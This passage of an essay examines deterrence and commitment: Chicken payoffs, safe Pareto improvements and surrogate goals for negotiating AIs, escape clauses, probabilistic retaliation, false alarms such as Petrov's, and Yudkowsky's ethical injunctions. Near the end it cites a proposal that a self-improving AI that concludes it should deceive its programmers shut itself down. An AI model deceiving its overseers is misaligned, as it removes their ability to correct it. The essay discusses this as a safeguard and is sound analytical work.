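If a crash is worth −1000 to both Alice and Bob, it is enough for Alice to refuse to give way just over 0.2% of the time. Someone who puts avoiding extinction before everything else couldn't accept even this small risk of ending the world. The risk also has to be larger if Bob minds the catastrophe less than Alice does.

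The procedure deters Bob only if he can find out about it before he commits. If he has already committed because he expected her to swerve, her 15% chance of daring cannot change his decision.

They also need similar ideas of what is fair. Suppose the two AIs dividing 100 units get nothing if they fail to agree. The AI offered 33 has to accept slightly less than 75% of the time to make demanding 67 less profitable than demanding 50. More than a quarter of such negotiations would then fail, even though both AIs were trying to be fair.

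Finally, Alice has to follow through even after she learns that daring can only hurt her, so she must be updateless about Bob's commitment. She then faces the trade-off Soto described, because her prior determines whether she was right to be so firm.

### Making the clash less destructive

Another response lets both sides stay as stubborn as they were but changes what happens when they clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a *safe Pareto improvement* as a change in how a game is played that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before.

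In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets an expert representative decide whether to demand it. If both send armies to demand it, there is a devastating war. They could send only their leaders, but a country without an army would be invaded by one that had an army, so by default both raise armies. The two parliaments can improve on this in three steps:

1. They forbid the representatives to raise armies, so each only decides whether the leader will demand the desert.
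2. They tell the representatives to treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as war.
3. They make each instruction apply only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could profit by secretly keeping its army.

| Who demands the desert | Result with armies | Payoffs the representatives use | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
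| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but there is no war when both demand the desert. If each would have demanded it with probability 1/4, the agreement removes a 1 in 16 chance of war and raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries need only assume that the representatives ignore any option that is worse whatever the other side does, and play games with the same structure in the same way. They don't need to know the probabilities or agree on who deserves the desert.

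The second step is essential. If the representatives used the real payoffs, demanding the desert would be better whatever the other side did, so both would always demand it. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and received 2 would then get only 1, so the change would no longer be safe.

*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year. A possible victim gives its AI a strong dislike of something harmless, such as the existence of a platinum sphere of a particular size. Someone who would have threatened to end the world can then threaten to make the sphere instead, which does no harm if the AI refuses and the threat is carried out. The AI must be as likely to give in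 to this threat as to the original one, and this threat must be somewhat easier to carry out, or the threatener would have no reason to switch.

Agents that can read each other's programs could also add a clause to their existing policies. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. Under this clause, if both programs contain it and the demands still conflict, each side will try to take over without using a doomsday device. Neither agent changes its demand, but their conflict doesn't destroy the world.

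### When would both sides agree?

An agreement that benefits everyone compared with their original policies can still fail if somebody expects the agreement to change those policies. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three risks. An agent might demand more because conflict has become less harmful. An opponent might refuse to take part and bargain harder against anyone who does. And the two sides might insist on different agreements of this kind, and would then have to bargain over which one to adopt.

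*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and would end up no worse off than if it had given in to the other's demands completely. The agents must be able to verify how the others' programs would have responded to different opponents, and must believe that those who refuse to take part won't punish those who do. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that being able to read each other's programs has a drawback, since it makes aggressive commitments more credible.

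In *token games*, players choose symbolic moves with no effect of their own and commit to acting on the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study token games and other safe improvements that rely on commitments others can verify only afterwards. They show that telling whether such an improvement exists can be done efficiently in some settings but is computationally hard in others.

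Their 2026 paper shows that ordinary Chicken has no safe improvement, even if the players can pay each other. Any new game has to keep each player's payoffs in the same proportions, or the players might play it differently. Every outcome except the crash already gives Alice and Bob a total of 6, the most they can get, so improving one of those outcomes for either player would harm the other. The payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 therefore have to stay as they are, and keeping the proportions then fixes the crash at −9 as well.

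One becomes possible if Bob can also concede completely, which gives Alice 8 and himself 0. He would never choose this by default, but with payments between them, the option allows every payoff v to become 0.5v + 2.5. When both dare, each now gets −2 instead of −9. They reach that figure through a lottery that still ends in a real crash 5 times in 12, so it would offer poor protection if a crash would end the world.

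Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest that the players sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both choose to dare. The players commit to swerving if that happens, and paying the outsider is as bad for them as the crash would have been. An outsider who expects the balanced solution should pay up to 24/36, or two thirds, for the security, and the players keep that money whatever happens. This could work well for companies in a costly dispute. But nobody could pay a debt as bad as the end of the world, so players facing that outcome would need a harmless event that they could treat as equally bad when they bargain.

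The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but worries that hasty commitments could prevent this. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if an agent adopts them before it settles its other bargaining commitments. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal first has something to lose from threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to demand too much. If it has already rushed to commit to its demands, its opponents may no longer have any reason to accept the surrogate goal.

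## Can a policy make an exception for catastrophe and still work?

Most arrangements that make a clash less destructive require the other side to take part. A defender acting alone can instead try to write an exception into her own policy. The obvious exception, to retaliate unless doing so would end the world, is too broad if retaliation is certain to end the world. It would then apply every time, and an enemy that knew about it would have nothing to fear. A useful exception must be narrow enough to spare the world in some cases without assuring the enemy that an attack will go unanswered.

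### What escape clauses gain and cost

Economists call a provision that suspends a rule in exceptional circumstances an *escape clause*. For example, a government may appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, so that people expect stable prices, but keep the power to dismiss her, though using it would do the government some harm. She holds firm in an ordinary downturn, when dismissing her would do the government more harm than good, but gives way in an extreme one to avoid being dismissed.

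An exception is easy to design if outsiders can check whether it applies. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who wants to save, doesn't yet know how badly she will need money, and expects to be tempted to overspend. If other people could verify her need, she could sign a contract that released her savings only when the need was real. The exception is hard to design because only she will know how badly she needs the money.

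Suppose she has $100 for this year and next, and her utility from spending is logarithmic. Before the year begins, she wants to spend $33 this year if her needs are ordinary and $60 if they are pressing, which means she gives this year's spending three times as much weight when her needs are pressing. Once the year begins, she gives next year only half the weight she thinks it deserves. If her savings plan lets her choose between $33 and $60, she will use the exception for pressing needs and take the $60 even in an ordinary year.

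Amador and colleagues find that, under a condition on how her possible needs are distributed, the best rule is a minimum level of savings. She can spend freely up to a limit, but she can't exceed it by claiming a greater need. In the example, a limit of $60 stops her spending $75 in a pressing year, although she still spends $50 in an ordinary one. The rule allows no exceptions above the limit because anyone who spent that much would be spending more than she would have approved beforehand, however great her need.

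One alternative is to let anyone use the exception if they accept a penalty. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the earlier results and showed that the best rule can include a penalty that benefits nobody. In a related working paper, Ambrus and Egorov use this to explain why banks and pension plans charge for early withdrawal. The charge discourages people who are only tempted to withdraw, while people in real need pay it.

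Another option is to have someone check the claim. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider an organisation that sets a spending limit for a manager who knows more than it does but wants to spend too much. If an audit is cheap enough, the best rule combines the limit with an escape clause. The manager can spend freely up to the limit, and a manager who needs much more can ask for an audit and receive whatever it justifies. The audit also restrains managers who don't ask for one, because they can't get a large budget just by claiming to need it.

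Halac and Yared give Germany's fiscal rule as an example. Until 2010, the government could exceed its deficit limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The clause that replaced it covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both its use and a plan for repaying the debt. The change made the exception harder to abuse by defining it more precisely and having parliament judge whether it applied.

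Even an exception that nobody abuses can do harm if people foresee it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, examines a government that promises to keep its exchange rate fixed except after a severe shock to employment. Workers agree on their wages in advance. If they think the government may devalue, which would raise prices, they ask for higher wages. In years when the government doesn't use the exception, those wages are too high and unemployment rises.

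Expectations of devaluation can also be self-fulfilling. In one of Obstfeld's examples, a political penalty for devaluing is set so that the government should devalue in 13.5% of periods. The loss to society is then 1.90 on his scale, compared with 2.16 under a rate that never changes. But under the same penalty, workers may expect devaluation in 44.6% of periods. Wages then rise so much that the government does devalue that often, and the loss is 2.65, which is worse than under the fixed rate. The government can't ensure that the exception leads to the better result.

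These models explain why a defender can't rely on her own judgement that an exception applies. After an attack she would always rather hold back, so she is tempted to decide that it does. If she announces that she will overlook any strike that seems accidental, the enemy has a reason to make its strikes look accidental. A penalty for using the exception would have to be so severe that she would rather end the world than incur it, and an audit would have to be possible within minutes.

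### Threats that leave something to chance

A defender can avoid judging exceptions by making retaliation likely instead of certain. This idea comes from Schelling, who called it the threat that leaves something to chance. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, quotes his explanation that the threatener does not fully control the final decision. The threat amounts to "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

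History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts a version of Schelling's example of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, each trying to get her way. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because jumping would kill them both. But one climber starts dancing closer and closer to the edge. She only has to convince the other that she will accept a higher risk of slipping, not that she would deliberately kill them both. A threat to take a 60% chance of falling may therefore be credible.

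The same reasoning applies to retaliation. Suppose a calculating attacker gains 10 if the defender holds back and loses 100 if she retaliates, and let r be the probability that she retaliates. Attacking is worth 10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r on average, so the attacker is deterred if r is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If r is 0.2, attacking is worth −12. Certain retaliation would lower that to −100, but an attacker that only compares its options won't attack in either case.

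The defender benefits because threats sometimes fail. With the illustrative payoffs used throughout, her expected utility was −10 when the chance of attack was 1% and retaliation was certain. If she retaliates with probability 0.2 and the chance of attack stays at 1%, her expected utility is 0.01 × (0.2 × −1000 + 0.8 × −100) = −2.8. On average, she makes an exception four out of five times that the threat fails, and the enemy can't exploit this because it doesn't know in advance whether she will retaliate.

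The weaker threat leaves less room for error. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, warned against thinking that a tripwire either works or doesn't, since an enemy's expectations cover a range of probabilities. An enemy that underestimates r by half is still deterred if the true figure is 0.2, but not if it is 0.15. Weiner argues that in nuclear strategy, a threat of total destruction can still work when the enemy misunderstands a good deal, because no plausible misreading makes it tolerable, whereas a graduated threat works only if the enemy reads it correctly.

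The attacker may also be desperate. Weiner cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people take very risky gambles to avoid losses. Even without that bias, a leader who expects to lose 30 by doing nothing will prefer an attack with an expected loss of 12. To deter that leader, the defender has to retaliate with a probability above 4/11, or about 36%.

Leaving retaliation to chance does not by itself make the defender willing to carry it out. If she rolls a die after an attack and the result calls for retaliation, she has as much reason to hold back as she would without the die. An enemy that understands this will ignore the die. So the uncertainty has to come from something she doesn't control, such as an automatic system, a confused chain of command or officers who may act on their own. A doomsday machine that went off one time in five would qualify.

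Partial retaliation also helps less than it may seem to when extinction is extremely bad. If the end of the world is worth −1,000,000 to the defender, retaliating with probability 0.2 scores about −2,000, far below the −20 of having no commitment. If the attacker also values the end of the world at −1,000,000, a much smaller threat is enough to deter it. A 1 in 50,000 chance of retaliation makes attacking worth about −10 to the attacker and leaves the defender with a score of only about −1.2. But it is hard to believe that a government could set its chance of retaliating so precisely, or that an enemy would notice such a small risk.

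### False alarms

The calculation assumes that the defender knows when she has been attacked. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a false alarm that she can't distinguish from a real attack. Certain retaliation then ends the world in 2% of cases and scores −20, no better than having no commitment. Retaliating with probability 0.2 loses 2.8 points to real attacks and 2 to false alarms, so it scores −4.8 if it deters attacks as well as certain retaliation does. Even if the weaker threat let the chance of attack rise from 1% to 6%, this policy would score better than certain retaliation or no commitment.

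An alarm is also weaker evidence of an attack when deterrence works well, so a defender who carries out her threat is more likely to be responding to an attack that never happened. If she has made no commitment and faces a 20% chance of attack, about 20 alarms in 21 are real. If her commitment cuts that chance to 1%, only half are real, and if it cuts the chance to 0.1%, only 1 in 11 is real.

In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched first one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He had reason to distrust the system, ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Weiner quotes Petrov's remark, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," and thinks another officer would probably have reported an attack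 and started a nuclear war.

Petrov's last reason shows how an exception can leave deterrence almost as strong. Suppose that real attacks and false alarms were equally likely beforehand, that one in 1,000 real attacks would begin with five missiles, and that half of all false alarms would look like this one. The odds would then be 500 to 1 that the alarm was false. An American planner who knew that Soviet officers ignored such small attacks would have gained little, because five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. The exception covered alarms that were probably false, but not the attacks that the Soviet Union most needed to deter.

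A defender can write a similar exception into her policy by waiting for independent confirmation. Suppose a second check removes 90% of false alarms but fails to confirm 5% of real attacks, and the chance of attack remains 1% whenever she threatens to retaliate. The policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Loss through real attacks | Loss through false alarms | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
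| Never retaliate | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Always retaliate | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Retaliate with probability 0.2 | 2.8 | 2 | −4.8 |
| Always retaliate after confirmation | 9.55 | 1 | −10.55 |
| Retaliate with probability 0.2 after confirmation | 2.71 | 0.2 | −2.91 |

Confirmation helps only if the defender can safely wait for it. If an attack would destroy her missiles on the ground, an enemy may hope to destroy them before she has confirmed the attack, so her threat will deter the enemy less. She can wait more safely if some of her weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive.

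The table also depends on her knowing how often alarms are false and how often somebody will act on them. Weiner doubts that governments know either. Following the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, Weiner thinks luck explains much of the record of narrowly avoided disasters, which people often cite as evidence that deterrence fails safely because somebody sensible always steps in. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, President Kennedy and his advisers did not know that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already usable. Hydrogen bombs that fell by accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, probably should have exploded.

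If Weiner is right, leaders have been leaving more things to chance than they meant to, and can't identify those things in advance. A defender who aims for a 20% chance of retaliation may then have a much more dangerous policy than the table suggests, because the risk she chooses is added to the risk of accidents she doesn't know about.

### Letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays unopened in a safe on board unless that happens. When the prime minister leaves office, the navy destroys the letters unread. The usual accounts give four possible instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under the command of an ally.

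A prime minister can use the letters to make a secret exception. An enemy that can't find out what they contain has to estimate the chance that they order retaliation. If it puts the chance at 20%, attacking is worth −12 to the calculating attacker described above, the same as if the defender had really arranged to retaliate 20% of the time. A prime minister who orders the commanders to hold back then scores −1, like any successful bluffer. Retaliation by one submarine would be terrible but might not end the world. The same secrecy could also hide an exception to a much larger threat.

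This is the bluff that Kavka and Pruss discussed, except that the person bluffing doesn't have to announce anything false. Secrecy makes the bluff easier to sustain, since a leader who has decided not to retaliate can leave her enemies, and even her own commanders, in doubt. But secrecy doesn't protect against an enemy that can predict what a particular prime minister would write. If every prime minister were known to think that retaliation after a failed threat is irrational, enemies could infer what was in the letters without seeing them.

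The letters settle what a submarine commander should do, but the commander still has to decide whether the government is really gone or the submarine has just lost contact with it. By some accounts, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A commander who wrongly concluded that the government was gone would apply the prime minister's instructions in a situation she never meant them to cover. The commander can at least look for more evidence while the submarine stays hidden, whereas Petrov had only minutes to do so.

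### Rules for people who may be mistaken

A defender who reserves the right to judge exceptions has to ask how reliable her judgement will be. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky describes rules for people who can't fully trust their own reasoning. An *ethical injunction* forbids an act even when it seems right. His example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because if killing them seems right, it is far more likely that you have made a mistake.

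Yudkowsky gives two reasons for such rules. The first is that people run on what he calls corrupted hardware. When someone concludes that it is time to rob banks for the greater good, it is more likely that self-interest has corrupted their reasoning than that the conclusion is true. The second is that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person's model of the situation leaves out, so such an act can look good in every calculation the person knows how to make. He compares this to a fair lottery, in which some ticket will win but nobody is justified in expecting theirs to win.

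Suppose breaking a rule is necessary in 1 of every 10,000 cases. You always recognise that case, but you also mistakenly think breaking the rule is necessary in 1% of the others. If you break the rule whenever it seems necessary, you will be wrong about 100 times for every time you are right. Doing so does more good than harm only if the benefit in the real case is more than about 100 times the harm done by a mistake.

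The argument doesn't show that one should never break a rule. Yudkowsky describes how the saboteur Knut Haukelid sank a Norwegian ferry during the Second World War to stop heavy water from reaching Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman had found the saboteurs on board and let them stay, believing they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died. On the odds above, sinking the ferry was justified if stopping a German bomb would have saved more than about 1,800 lives. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to criticise the decision.

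One objection is that a person who knows her weaknesses can allow for them and calculate again. This works if the second calculation makes its errors independently of the first. Petrov's radar was valuable because it didn't share the satellites' faults. If the second calculation also mistakes a false need for a real one 1% of the time, only about 1 of the 100 false cases passes, and a need that passes both tests is real about half the time. But if whatever misled her the first time also affects her second attempt, perhaps 90 of the 100 will pass, and the second calculation adds little evidence. Yudkowsky makes this point when he asks why reasoning about one's own reasoning should be immune from corruption.

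Yudkowsky would therefore have some rules operate automatically. He imagines a self-improving AI whose designers haven't finished specifying its goals. If the AI ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers, the most likely explanation is an error in its goals, so it should shut itself down without recalculating. Like a doomsday machine, this rule takes the decision away from the agent at the critical moment, but an unnecessary shutdown only wastes some time and can be reversed. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know the mathematics needed to build such a rule, and wasn't sure he could endorse absolute injunctions for people in every possible state of knowledge.

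### Forbidding the act and commanding it

One could try to use the argument to defend retaliation. If a defender can't trust her judgement in a crisis, perhaps she shouldn't trust it when she decides to abandon her policy, since she may be frightened or the enemy may have manipulated her. On this view, a rule requiring retaliation protects her from her own weakness, just as a rule forbidding murder does.

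But the two rules differ in what happens when somebody breaks them by mistake. Wrongly breaking a rule against ending the world ends it, whereas a defender who wrongly breaks a rule that commands her to end the world has failed to carry out a threat, and everyone her retaliation would have killed is still alive. Retaliation can't be undone, but she may be able to correct a failure to retaliate, since a defender whose weapons have survived can still use them an hour later.

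Her lapse also does little to weaken the threat. She deters the calculating attacker as long as she retaliates more than 1 time in 11. Even if she meant to retaliate every time but lost her nerve in 8 cases out of 10, attacking would still be a bad bet. A rule that commands a catastrophe can therefore tolerate a high rate of wrongful exceptions, unlike a rule that forbids one, which can tolerate almost none.

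A rule commanding retaliation also depends on an unreliable judgement, because somebody has to decide whether an attack is real. Suppose a real attack occurs on one day in 10,000 and the warning system wrongly indicates an attack on 1% of the other days. As in the earlier calculation, only about 1% of warnings are real, so a defender who retaliates automatically will almost certainly destroy the world because of a false warning. A rule that forbids retaliation avoids this risk because no warning can trigger it.

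The rule that forbids retaliation still has a drawback. If the enemy learns of it, the chance of attack returns to 20% and the defender's expected utility to −20, whereas retaliating with probability 0.2 gives −4.8 even with false alarms included. Someone who trusts these figures and values the end of the world at −1000 can reasonably decide that an absolute prohibition is too cautious. If they value it at −1,000,000, the same partial threat gives about −4,000 and the prohibition is much better. Someone who distrusts the figures also has reason to prefer the prohibition, because it prevents retaliation after a false alarm, however likely false alarms are.

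### Madness and the offer to destroy the world

Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* applied Yudkowsky's argument to the wager in which Omega asks the agent to blow up our region of the universe. One commenter replied that raising the stakes doesn't work, because you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer from Omega. Another pointed out that this objection also applies to the original request for $100, which you should doubt too if meeting Omega is less likely than madness.

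The stakes matter because they change how much you lose if you are deluded, although they needn't make delusion more likely. Suppose that, beforehand, a delusion that Omega is asking you to pay is d times as likely as a real game, whichever way the coin lands. A policy of paying $100 gains $4,950 on average in a real game and loses $100 in a delusion, so it is worthwhile if d is less than 49.5. If value adds up from region to region, a policy of destroying our region gains 4.5 regions on average in a real game and loses 1 in a delusion, so it is worthwhile only if d is less than 4.5. A person on Earth should probably refuse both requests, since delusions about powerful beings are common and nobody has ever met Omega.

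An updateless agent can accept this calculation and still choose by its prior, because the prior includes worlds in which the agent is deluded, and its policy has to do well in those worlds too. The argument from madness therefore shows only that most real agents would refuse if they had a sensible prior.

Several commenters complained that this avoids the question. One called it "still a dodge" and asked what the answer would be if you weren't insane. Another suggested imagining a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept such promises, so that believing the offer isn't a sign of insanity. This second commenter found the choice much less disturbing when other people faced similar ones, and suspected that some of the original discomfort was about what others would think.

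The complaint is fair if the wager is meant to test a theory. Nesov stipulates that Omega is real and honest, so anyone who denies this is describing a different case. If a theory recommends destroying our region under those conditions, the recommendation isn't right just because the conditions are unlikely. But how unlikely they are matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to live by the theory, because she can't stipulate that her own perceptions are reliable.

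The argument from madness also depends on who carries out the destruction. In the wager over ten regions, a deluded agent that agrees will itself blow up our region, if it has the means. In Fallenstein's wager, the agent only chooses T, and Omega carries out the destruction. If Omega is a delusion, choosing T does no harm. An updateless agent that doubts its own sanity therefore still has reason to choose T, and anyone who thinks that choice is wrong needs a different objection.
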